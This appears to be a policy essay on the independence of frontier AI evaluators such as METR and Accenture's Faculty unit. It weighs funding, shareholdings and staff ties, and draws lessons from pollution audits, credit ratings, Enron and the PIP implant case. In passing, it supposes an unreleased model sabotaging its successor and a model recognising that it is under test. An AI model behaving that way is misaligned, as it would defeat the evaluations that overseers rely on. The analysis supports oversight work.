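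The deal also made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Accenture confirmed that the deal would run for three years but declined to discuss the finances (Szkutak, 2025, *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*). Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

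On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to bring evaluators into the company, Anthropic chose Accenture to provide some of them. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to lead the work, which includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

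Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified this by the "importance and urgency of this work" and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had proposed the same kind of funding in its Advanced AI Framework in June. ANI also reports that the agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

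There is a reasonable case for choosing Accenture. It can provide many people quickly and knows how businesses use these models, which a small research group may not. It could survive losing Anthropic's business much more easily than a start-up could. Accenture also uses Claude, so it would suffer from some of the model's faults.

The evaluation contract may be a small part of what Accenture stands to gain from Anthropic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Faculty makes $2 million a year from the evaluation while the rest of Accenture makes $20 million from services built on Claude. If a harsh report carried a 50% risk of ending the whole relationship, silence would be worth $110 million, compared with $10 million if only the evaluation contract were at risk. Accenture also has a far larger reputation to lose, so this doesn't show that silence would be profitable. Anyone judging Faculty's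 independence should still look at all of Accenture's business with Anthropic, but the terms of most of that business are private.

Advocacy is an even clearer problem, because Accenture's staff are trying to persuade banks and hospitals that Claude is safe enough to use, while Faculty's staff may have to report that one of Claude's safeguards doesn't work. When NPR asked about the apparent conflict, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which did not address it.

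On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, their minimum conditions are that no frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator, that the evaluator has no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, and that no payment depends on its findings. Anthropic could pay Faculty a fixed fee under these conditions, but they are very hard to reconcile with a business group that Accenture built around Claude.

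In October Anthropic published its own conditions for evaluators of frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026): expertise, adequate access, freedom to publish, and economic and operational independence from the company they evaluate. Anthropic named Accenture as one of its evaluators in the same announcement. Accenture could perhaps argue that Faculty is operationally separate from the staff who sell Claude, but it is much harder to argue that Accenture is economically independent of Anthropic. To judge the operational separation, it would help to know who sets Faculty's budget and what its managers' bonuses depend on.

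Anthropic's tiers limit the problem for now. METR, which uses its own money, was the only evaluator in the top tier in October, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Extending access in that order is sensible. Anthropic has described both Faculty's and METR's work as embedded evaluation, but that description alone is not a reason to treat them as equivalent.

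### METR's money and personal ties

METR has grown quickly on donations. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND to evaluate new models before release (RAND, 2024). METR itself received $13.6 million in contributions that year, according to its tax filing. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months.

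Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* misleadingly annualises METR's latest six-month fundraising figure to $142 million. METR may not raise as much in the next six months, and donors often spread a commitment over several years. Still, METR has far more money than it had in 2024, which should make it easier to turn down a developer's terms. For comparison, Anthropic's share of the planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year.

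METR takes no payment from developers but has disclosed that it uses their products for free. Free access can be valuable because a large test of AI agents uses a lot of computing power.

METR works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' employees, according to NPR. In one report, METR disclosed that some of the people directly involved in the evaluation had "close personal relationships with AI company staff." It recently adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias.

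These ties can make an evaluator better at its job. An engineer may mention over lunch that a safety test keeps breaking, and METR will know to ask about it. But the evaluator may also come to see a developer's safety staff as colleagues who are doing their best in a difficult company. Even if that view is accurate, it can make the evaluator reluctant to say publicly that the staff's work is inadequate.

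Working inside a developer's offices could strengthen these feelings. Infobae reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space and company computers, and that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can compel a bank to cooperate, while METR's staff need Anthropic's permission to be there. Anthropic has agreed, though, that it can't veto what they publish.

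### Donors who own part of a developer

In September Kevin Bass, who writes a newsletter on Substack, alleged that METR indirectly depends on money tied to Anthropic's success, and he called for Congress to investigate. His post drew nearly five million views. Protos reported the allegation but said it had not evaluated whether the claim was true.

The allegation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos cites Forbes reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated that the stake could be as large as 0.8% of the company. It would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Bass claims that this wealth helps fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and that they in turn support METR.

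Moskovitz replied that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Protos also reports a commenter's objection that Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

Moskovitz's answer covers personal enrichment but not every possible conflict. A foundation that owns shares in Anthropic has more to give away when the company does well. If a damaging report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a 0.8% holding would lose about $77 million, which is more than METR raised in six months.

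The donor's shareholding would bias METR's reports only if the donor's money were an important part of METR's funding, METR's staff expected the donor to object to a harsh report, and they let that expectation affect what they wrote. The size of the shareholding doesn't establish any of these conditions. Donors to AI safety may also want tough evaluators, and may be angrier about a concealed danger than about a fall in the share price.

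But critics have pointed out that the usual rules don't cover outside investors. METR's ban on money from developers and their employees, for example, doesn't apply to an outside investor with a multibillion-dollar stake in a developer. An evaluator could reduce suspicion by publicly naming its large donors and disclosing whether they hold significant shares in companies it evaluates.

Critics can put pressure on evaluators too. According to AFP, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks and Bass are entitled to ask about these ties, but an evaluator facing such a campaign might try to prove its independence by judging Anthropic too harshly.

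### Independence policies compared

Evaluators disagree about which money is safe to take.

| | Money and support from developers | Other money | Staff with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR** | No payment, but free use of models | Donors, though not developers' employees | Weighs skills against possible bias and discloses close relationships |
| **Transluce** | No payment for its OpenAI pilot; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Mostly donors, with some earned income | OpenAI screens the embedded staff for conflicts of interest |
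| **Apollo Research** | Generally a market price, which never depends on the result | No grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | Nobody evaluates a company in which they have a financial interest |
| **AVERI** | Donations from employees of leading AI companies | Other donors, including an AI insurance company | Its founder worked at OpenAI for seven years |

METR and Transluce try to avoid taking money from developers, while Apollo and FAR.AI charge developers for their work. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges them to avoid subsidising private companies. This is a fair point, since donors who pay for METR to examine Anthropic are covering a cost that Anthropic could easily afford.

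A ban like Apollo's on pay that depends on the result prevents the most obvious abuse, but it doesn't solve DeAngelo's problem, because a developer can pay full price for a harsh report and then hire someone else. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A cap on the share of income that comes from developers, such as FAR.AI's 10%, is more useful because it limits how much income an evaluator loses when one of them leaves.

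For-profit evaluators may find such a cap difficult to accept. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August, and its investors will expect it to grow. Banks or law firms might also pay for its benchmarks, which measure how well models perform tasks in particular industries. But few buyers except developers and governments would pay to find out whether an unreleased model sabotages its successor.

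Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen the embedded staff for conflicts of interest as well as for security. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to reject somebody with shares in Anthropic but no comparable reason to reject somebody who is too friendly to OpenAI, so Transluce will need to check for that itself.

Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from developers' employees. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, described the employees who had donated as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability. That is plausible, and their donations suggest that some staff at these companies support independent audits. But many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so they may want audits strict enough to reassure the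 public but not to stop a model's launch.

AVERI's donors also include the AI Underwriting Company, and Brundage expects insurers to push developers towards audits by making them a condition of cover. An insurance business could therefore benefit if AVERI's proposals succeed, which gives it an interest in more auditing. That is different from an interest in lenient auditing, but both are worth disclosing, particularly because AVERI works on standards that other evaluators may have to follow.

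### Shares and jobs

Many people who can evaluate a frontier model learned how at a developer, and developers often pay staff partly in shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that employees usually have to wait before they can sell these shares. Someone who leaves a developer for an evaluator may therefore be unable to sell her shares, even if she wants to remove the conflict of interest.

Apollo's rule, as stated, covers only a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. It would keep a researcher who owns shares in Anthropic, her former employer, from evaluating Anthropic, but she could still evaluate OpenAI. Her shares might rise if she wrote a harsh report about OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. A stricter rule would bar her from evaluating any frontier developer, but that would rule out most of her work.

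Developers can also own shares in evaluators. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in 2025. The researchers' September letter would rule out evaluators that frontier developers own, but it is unclear from AFP's account whether this would include evaluators in which a developer holds only a small stake.

Several leading figures in the field used to work for the companies they now want to hold to account. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. Former employees know how a developer makes decisions and which of its reassurances to distrust, but they may also have friends or grudges there. Brundage came away from OpenAI convinced that companies "write their own rules". That is useful knowledge, but it also means he has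 already formed a firm opinion of his former employer.

Moves from an evaluator to a developer are more worrying because the job is still to come when the evaluation takes place. Suppose a researcher is reviewing the work of a developer's safety team that she hopes to join next year. She knows that the manager who will read her report may also read her application, though nobody has offered her a job and she may not have decided to apply. California's AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or negotiate such a job during an audit, but it doesn't cover hoping for one.

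The prospect of a job with the developer could also make an evaluator's staff member more critical. A developer that wants to find serious flaws has good reason to hire someone who has just found several, so a tough report might be her best way to get hired. Her incentives depend on what kind of people she thinks the developer wants, and the evaluator can't control that.

### Scarce expertise and the limits of disclosure

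Qualified people without ties to AI companies can be hard to find, according to Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government. People with the expertise have probably met developers' staff during their careers, he told NPR. Barnes has said that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even with its new funding.

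Strict exclusions can therefore deprive an evaluator of much of its expertise. An evaluator with 40 employees might have eight who know how to test a model for sabotage. If three of them used to work at the developer and a fourth is married to one of its engineers, excluding them all halves the team. The remaining four may be more impartial than the full team, but they are more likely to miss something.

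Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also evaluate models. They could supply some evaluators who have fewer ties to developers. But few of them have experience with the systems that developers use internally, which is where evaluators most need help.

The shortage of qualified people is a good defence of an evaluator that employs a former OpenAI researcher, because a ban on hiring such people would exclude much of the available talent. It is a weaker defence of Anthropic's choice of Accenture. Faculty's technical skill may be hard to replace, but an evaluator doesn't need to sell Claude, as Accenture does, to carry out an evaluation.

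When a tie is unavoidable, disclosure at least lets readers take it into account. A regulator who knows that a developer paid for a report can ask somebody else to repeat the most important test. Disclosure may also discourage ties that an evaluator would be embarrassed to explain, and it gives critics facts to argue about. But an evaluator that says nothing about its ties may look more independent than one that lists them. Much of what the public knows about METR's connections to developers, for example, comes from METR itself.

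But a disclosure leaves the incentive in place, and readers seldom learn how much it affected the evaluation. Readers of METR's statement about close personal relationships can't tell whether the person concerned wrote the conclusions or fixed a piece of software. METR could hardly publish more without invading its employees' privacy. In the case of the 200 transcripts, a reader who learned that the evaluator had a friend at the developer would have reason to doubt the 1% figure, but couldn't tell whether 1% or 6% was closer to the truth without seeing the ten doubtful transcripts.

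## What happened in other industries where the audited firm paid

Someone with no stake in the answer would have to re-examine the same evidence to measure how much a tie to a developer changes an evaluator's findings. Nobody appears to have done this systematically for frontier AI. Researchers have come much closer in older industries, and the best study is about factory pollution in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

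Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The report goes to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The written safeguards seemed strict. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

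Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one, so any large difference between the groups afterwards was probably due to the reform. The new system had four parts:

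- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

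The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect a second reading. The percentages below are calculated from the study's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors reported a reading within the legal limit** | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| **Engineers found a reading within the limit** | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| **Difference** | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

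Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as legal. The reform cut these false reports by roughly 80%.

The false readings clustered just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19% there. The auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, and the engineers found 59%. A reading just under the limit was less likely to attract attention than a suspiciously good one. Some auditors had probably not measured anything, since plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory.

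Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new system. The difference therefore did not arise just because honest auditors had moved to the new system. These firms knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when their income no longer depended on the plant.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). This result is less secure than the one on false reports, because the reduction came almost entirely from water pollution and a few extremely dirty plants account for much of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. The proportion of readings within the legal limit hardly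 changed.

The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit. An honest report therefore put the worst polluters at serious risk of punishment but was fairly harmless for the others, and the worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up.

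The experiment is not enough on its own to justify taking payment out of the audited firm's hands, though people often cite it for that. The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the repeat checks together, then added accuracy pay in the second year, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Any one of them might have achieved little without the others. If the pool had paid auditors but plants had still chosen them, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would have won more work. If nobody had repeated the readings, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented the numbers as before.

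The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed. They also warn that the benefits might fade over time, for instance if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

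### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors use the grades, but the company that issues the bonds usually pays the agency. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment arrangements.

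*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the economy can't easily explain the rise, since Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

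Using bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of a fifth of a category. The rise lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

A higher rating can still be accurate, however. Bonsall argued in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) that issuers can share private information more easily with an agency they have a contract with. Suppose a manufacturer has a large unannounced order. An agency that works only for investors doesn't know about the order and rates the company cautiously, while an agency under contract sees the order and correctly rates the company higher. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers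 became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors.

Bonsall's account does not easily explain why only certain bonds gained, although weaker borrowers may also have had more private information worth sharing. It is still a serious objection, and it applies to AI. A developer may show more to an evaluator it has hired than to one it barely knows. Cutting the financial tie could then make an evaluator more impartial but less well informed, unless something else secured its access.

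Competition between rating agencies hasn't reliably helped. Fitch, a competitor of S&P and Moody's, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* and found that as Fitch's share of an industry rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less informative about bond prices.

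The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one of the study's calculations, when Fitch's share was low, companies with a low ("speculative") grade from S&P were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good ("investment") grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Competition may not have caused all of this, because Fitch did not enter industries at random and may have grown fastest where companies were hard to judge. Becker and Milbourn tested that possibility and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well where competition was strong. They also got similar results using only the growth predictable from Fitch's position in 1995. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question because the direction of cause is hard to establish. Becker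 and Milbourn's result deserves less weight than the Gujarat experiment, but it is a good reason not to assume that more evaluators would mean stricter ones.

One possible explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces. In DeAngelo's terms, a new competitor leaves an agency with less to lose from exposure and makes each client's threat to leave more credible.

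### Enron's auditor

Enron, an American energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting.

Andersen had also advised Enron on some of the partnerships it used to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. An investigation commissioned by Enron's board and led by the law professor William Powers found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for this advice. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on these partnerships, so it was judging its own work as well as a valuable client's.

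Senior Andersen staff knew the account was risky. In February 2001 they met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, considered that its fees might one day reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Andersen employees later destroyed large numbers of Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

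Most of the criticism was about the consulting fees Enron paid its auditor, and Congress restricted which other services auditors could sell to their clients when it created a new audit oversight board. But the $25 million audit fee alone would have given the auditor a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Enron's collapse also doesn't show what effect such fees usually have, because other large companies paid their auditors comparable sums for consulting and did not turn out to be frauds.

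The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. The firm as a whole had far more to lose than Enron could pay it, so it should have been strict. But the careers of the partners who handled Enron depended on that account. The same could be true of staff at any large company that evaluates AI, even if the company could easily afford to lose a developer as a client.

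### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. PIP could sell them throughout the European Union because TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP had chosen and paid, had approved PIP's quality system.

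TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a German patient's case. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before inspectors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court sentenced PIP's founder to prison in 2013.

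The case doesn't show that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient with PIP. The company has always said that PIP deceived it too. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not generally oblige a certifier to make surprise visits or test products unless it had evidence that something was wrong. In 2021, however, the Paris court of appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

Purchase records would probably have exposed PIP, because they would have shown that it was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. A certifier with no financial tie to PIP would also have missed this if it had looked only at what the company prepared for an announced visit. Similarly, if an AI developer chooses the model, the week and the logs for an evaluation, even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer may see only what the developer has prepared.

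### Studies of consulting fees that found no harm

*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the consulting fees a company paid its auditor and the chance that the auditor issued a going-concern opinion, which warns that the company may soon be unable to stay in business. Managers hate these warnings, so an auditor under a client's influence should give fewer of them. The study also found no significant link for audit fees or total fees.

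DeFond and colleagues think that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client. This is plausible, because investors are likely to sue the auditor if a company fails six months after a clean report.

Other researchers have studied profits instead of warnings. Managers can make profits look better by changing estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills, and a weak auditor may let them. Frankel and colleagues reported in 2002 that companies that paid their auditors high consulting fees were more likely to show signs of such changes. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew challenged that finding in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?* (2003). Their results for these estimates differed after they adjusted for each company's performance, and they found no significant link between auditors' fees and companies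 meeting analysts' forecasts.

Researchers could disagree for a long time over data like these, because companies choose both their auditors and how much consulting to buy. Suppose, for example, that companies that buy a lot of consulting are often in trouble, and honest auditors would warn about 20% of them, compared with 10% of other companies. If the consulting fees persuade auditors to drop half of their warnings about the first group, both groups end up with a warning rate of 10%. A researcher who can't see how much trouble each company was in will conclude that the fees made no difference. Researchers can also find an effect that doesn't exist, if fast-growing companies buy more consulting and have more unusual accounts for innocent reasons.

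The studies also use different signs of a bad audit. A going-concern opinion is public, and the auditor can easily be blamed later if it is wrong, so auditors may be careful about it while accepting small estimates that nobody will check. Neither sign directly measures the true state of the company's finances. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers could check an auditor's reading by taking another sample from the same pipe.

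A more basic limitation of these American studies is that the client paid every auditor. Researchers could compare auditors who earned more from a client with those who earned less, but not with auditors chosen and paid by someone else. If the main pressure comes from the client's power to replace its auditor, it could affect every auditor in the studies, and researchers would learn little about it by comparing fees.

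There is some evidence for this. In 2019 the American Accounting Association described a study of many financially distressed American companies, most of which had shopped for an opinion, meaning that they looked for an auditor who would give a more favourable one. These companies were less likely to receive a going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may fail, and their accounts contained more misstatements. The study is also observational, but it covers the threat of losing the client, which studies of consulting fees mostly leave out.

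The contrary studies should still lower confidence that a consulting contract by itself corrupts an audit. They are much weaker evidence that a company can safely choose and pay its auditor. If DeFond and colleagues are right about why American auditors behaved well, the result will apply only in industries where a lenient auditor can expect to be exposed and sued.

### How frontier AI compares

The table compares the conditions in which these auditors worked with those of frontier AI evaluators in late 2026.

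| | Gujarat pollution audits | Credit ratings | Company audits in the US | EU device certification | Frontier AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clients** | Hundreds of plants | Thousands of issuers | Thousands of companies | Many manufacturers | About six leading developers |
| **Agreed standards** | Numerical limits for each pollutant | A familiar scale, with each agency's own methods | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | Legal requirements for products and factories | Early standards for how to evaluate, none for how safe is safe enough |
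| **Auditor's liability** | Could lose certification, though checks were rare | Limited, as courts have often treated ratings as opinions | Investors and regulators can sue | Patients have sued, with mixed results | Largely untested |
| **Can anyone check later?** | Yes, within days | Yes, over years, from defaults | Partly, when a company fails or corrects its accounts | Yes, by testing the product | Yes for a repeatable test, rarely for a claim about catastrophe |
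| **Who controls access?** | The law requires the audit, but plants know the visit dates | The issuer chooses what private information to share | Auditors can demand records and refuse to sign | The manufacturer, mostly, in PIP's time | The developer, mostly by private contract |

Frontier AI looks worse in most rows of the table. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a team at that limit would lose about 7% of its work if it lost one client. An evaluator that split its work equally among six developers would lose 17%, and it couldn't replace the lost client because there is no seventh developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may protect their reputations better in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history gives little reason to rely on this.

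A lack of standards also makes leniency harder to prove. A second measurement exposes an auditor who writes down 140 milligrams when the chimney emits 300. But an AI evaluator can be lenient without reporting anything false, through how it counts doubtful transcripts or which questions it leaves out, so repeating its work might not settle whether it was lenient.

A further weakness is that AI evaluators have much less reason than American auditors to fear lawsuits, and that fear is the best explanation for the auditors' good behaviour. Someone harmed by a model would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty, which is difficult when the evaluator's contract was with the developer. They might not even be able to read the contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give access to non-public information through individually negotiated agreements, whose terms the public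 rarely sees.

Bonds default often enough for researchers to calculate how well ratings predict defaults, but AI catastrophes are too rare for the same calculation. Because there are only a handful of AI developers, researchers also couldn't compare industries as Becker and Milbourn did. They would have to judge evaluators largely by how the evaluators worked and how well they did on narrower questions.

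On narrower questions, though, AI could be easier to check than anything else in the table. The smoke from a chimney may have changed by the time an engineer returns ten days later, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. A second evaluator could give that copy the same tasks, with the same harness and settings, and compare the transcripts. The results would still differ somewhat by chance, and both tests could share a flaw, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. But if the developer let the second evaluator use the saved copy, the first evaluator would find it very hard to invent results, as Gujarat's auditors did, without being caught.

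Frontier AI has two other advantages. Some of its evaluators are funded mainly by donations, whereas Gujarat's auditors depended on fees and competed to offer the cheapest report. Evaluators may therefore start from a better position, though they can still want continued access or a developer's goodwill. There are also few developers, so the whole industry is cheap to monitor. A regulator could have a second team recheck every important evaluation of six companies, which would be impractical for the 20,000 plants that Gujarat's regulator oversees.

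In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine high-risk areas. They found that public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were critical and a few firms dominated the market, as in aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. The comparison doesn't measure whether these arrangements succeed. By those criteria, frontier AI has more in common with a nuclear plant than with a textile factory, but most of its evaluators are private organisations invited by the developer.

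The Gujarat reform also relied on powers the state already had. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once because of a violation, so an accurate report was a threat to them. The law already required the plants to be audited, and a plant that refused risked closure. The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work. If evaluators were randomly assigned to American AI developers today and paid from a common pool, a developer could still refuse to let them in.

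## Ways to make evaluators less dependent, and their costs

A developer can influence an evaluator by choosing it, paying it, deciding what it sees or publishes, or offering its staff jobs. No single remedy deals with all of these. Assigning evaluators at random, for instance, stops a developer from picking a lenient one but doesn't require the developer to hand over records. A regulator would need several remedies at once, and some of them need the same few experts.

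### Letting a regulator choose the evaluator

Under an assignment system, a regulator keeps a list of qualified evaluators and picks one for each developer, so evaluators no longer win work through a reputation for leniency. The developer could object that a team member owns shares in a competitor, but not that the team was harsh last time. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers picked auditors at random. Random selection also stops anyone from lobbying for a favourite.

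Choosing an evaluator at random only helps if several are eligible. Suppose three organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but one has advised the developer on its safeguards and another employs the developer's former head of biosecurity. Only the third could be chosen. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could subcontract specialist work. A regulator could therefore pick the lead auditor at random from a larger group and let it hire the biologists, provided that the biologists follow the same rules on conflicts of interest.

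When a regulator assigns evaluators, they depend on the regulator instead of the developer. Stein and colleagues expect that auditors appointed by a public body will work carefully because they want to be appointed again. But the paper adds that many such auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting. An official who wants to avoid trouble might also stop appointing the evaluator that finds the most problems. Choosing evaluators at random prevents this only if the official can't quietly remove names from the list.

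### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 spending levels. Koivula and Tlaie say this is in the same range as the average audit fees of large American companies in the S&P 500.

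One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to convene the founding members and supply the first money. That would be quick, but if contributions are voluntary, a large contributor can threaten to stop paying, so the fund that pays the evaluator might still depend on one developer. A compulsory levy avoids this problem, and New York already makes registered developers share the cost of its AI oversight office.

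Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. A hospital group would have good reason to pay for an honest test of whether a model gives safe medical advice, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could attack a power grid. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They called for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic was still choosing to pay Accenture directly.

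### What a levy of 0.1% would buy

Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's annual revenue run rate above $40 billion and Anthropic's above $65 billion. A levy of 0.1% on both would raise about

0.001 × ($40 billion + $65 billion) = $105 million a year.

Nobody has audited either figure. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so a levy on the previous year's actual revenue would raise less while the companies are growing quickly. Still, $105 million is a large sum in this field.

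| Funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| **0.1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic** | About $105 million a year |
| **METR's donations** | Commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, possibly to spend over several years |
| **UK AISI** | £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues |
| **CAISI under a draft federal bill** | $100 million a year |
| **Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment** | At least $400 million a year between them, on average |

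The figure for CAISI comes from Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, which describes the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

The levy would pay for yearly audits of OpenAI and Anthropic even at $50 million each, the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range. If it had to cover all six companies that signed the White House accord, it would provide $17.5 million for each audit. If an audit needs 25 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, and $2.5 million of computing, it would cost $15 million. Six audits would cost $90 million, leaving $15 million for other teams to repeat the most important tests. These costs are guesses, but they suggest that a small levy could support serious work.

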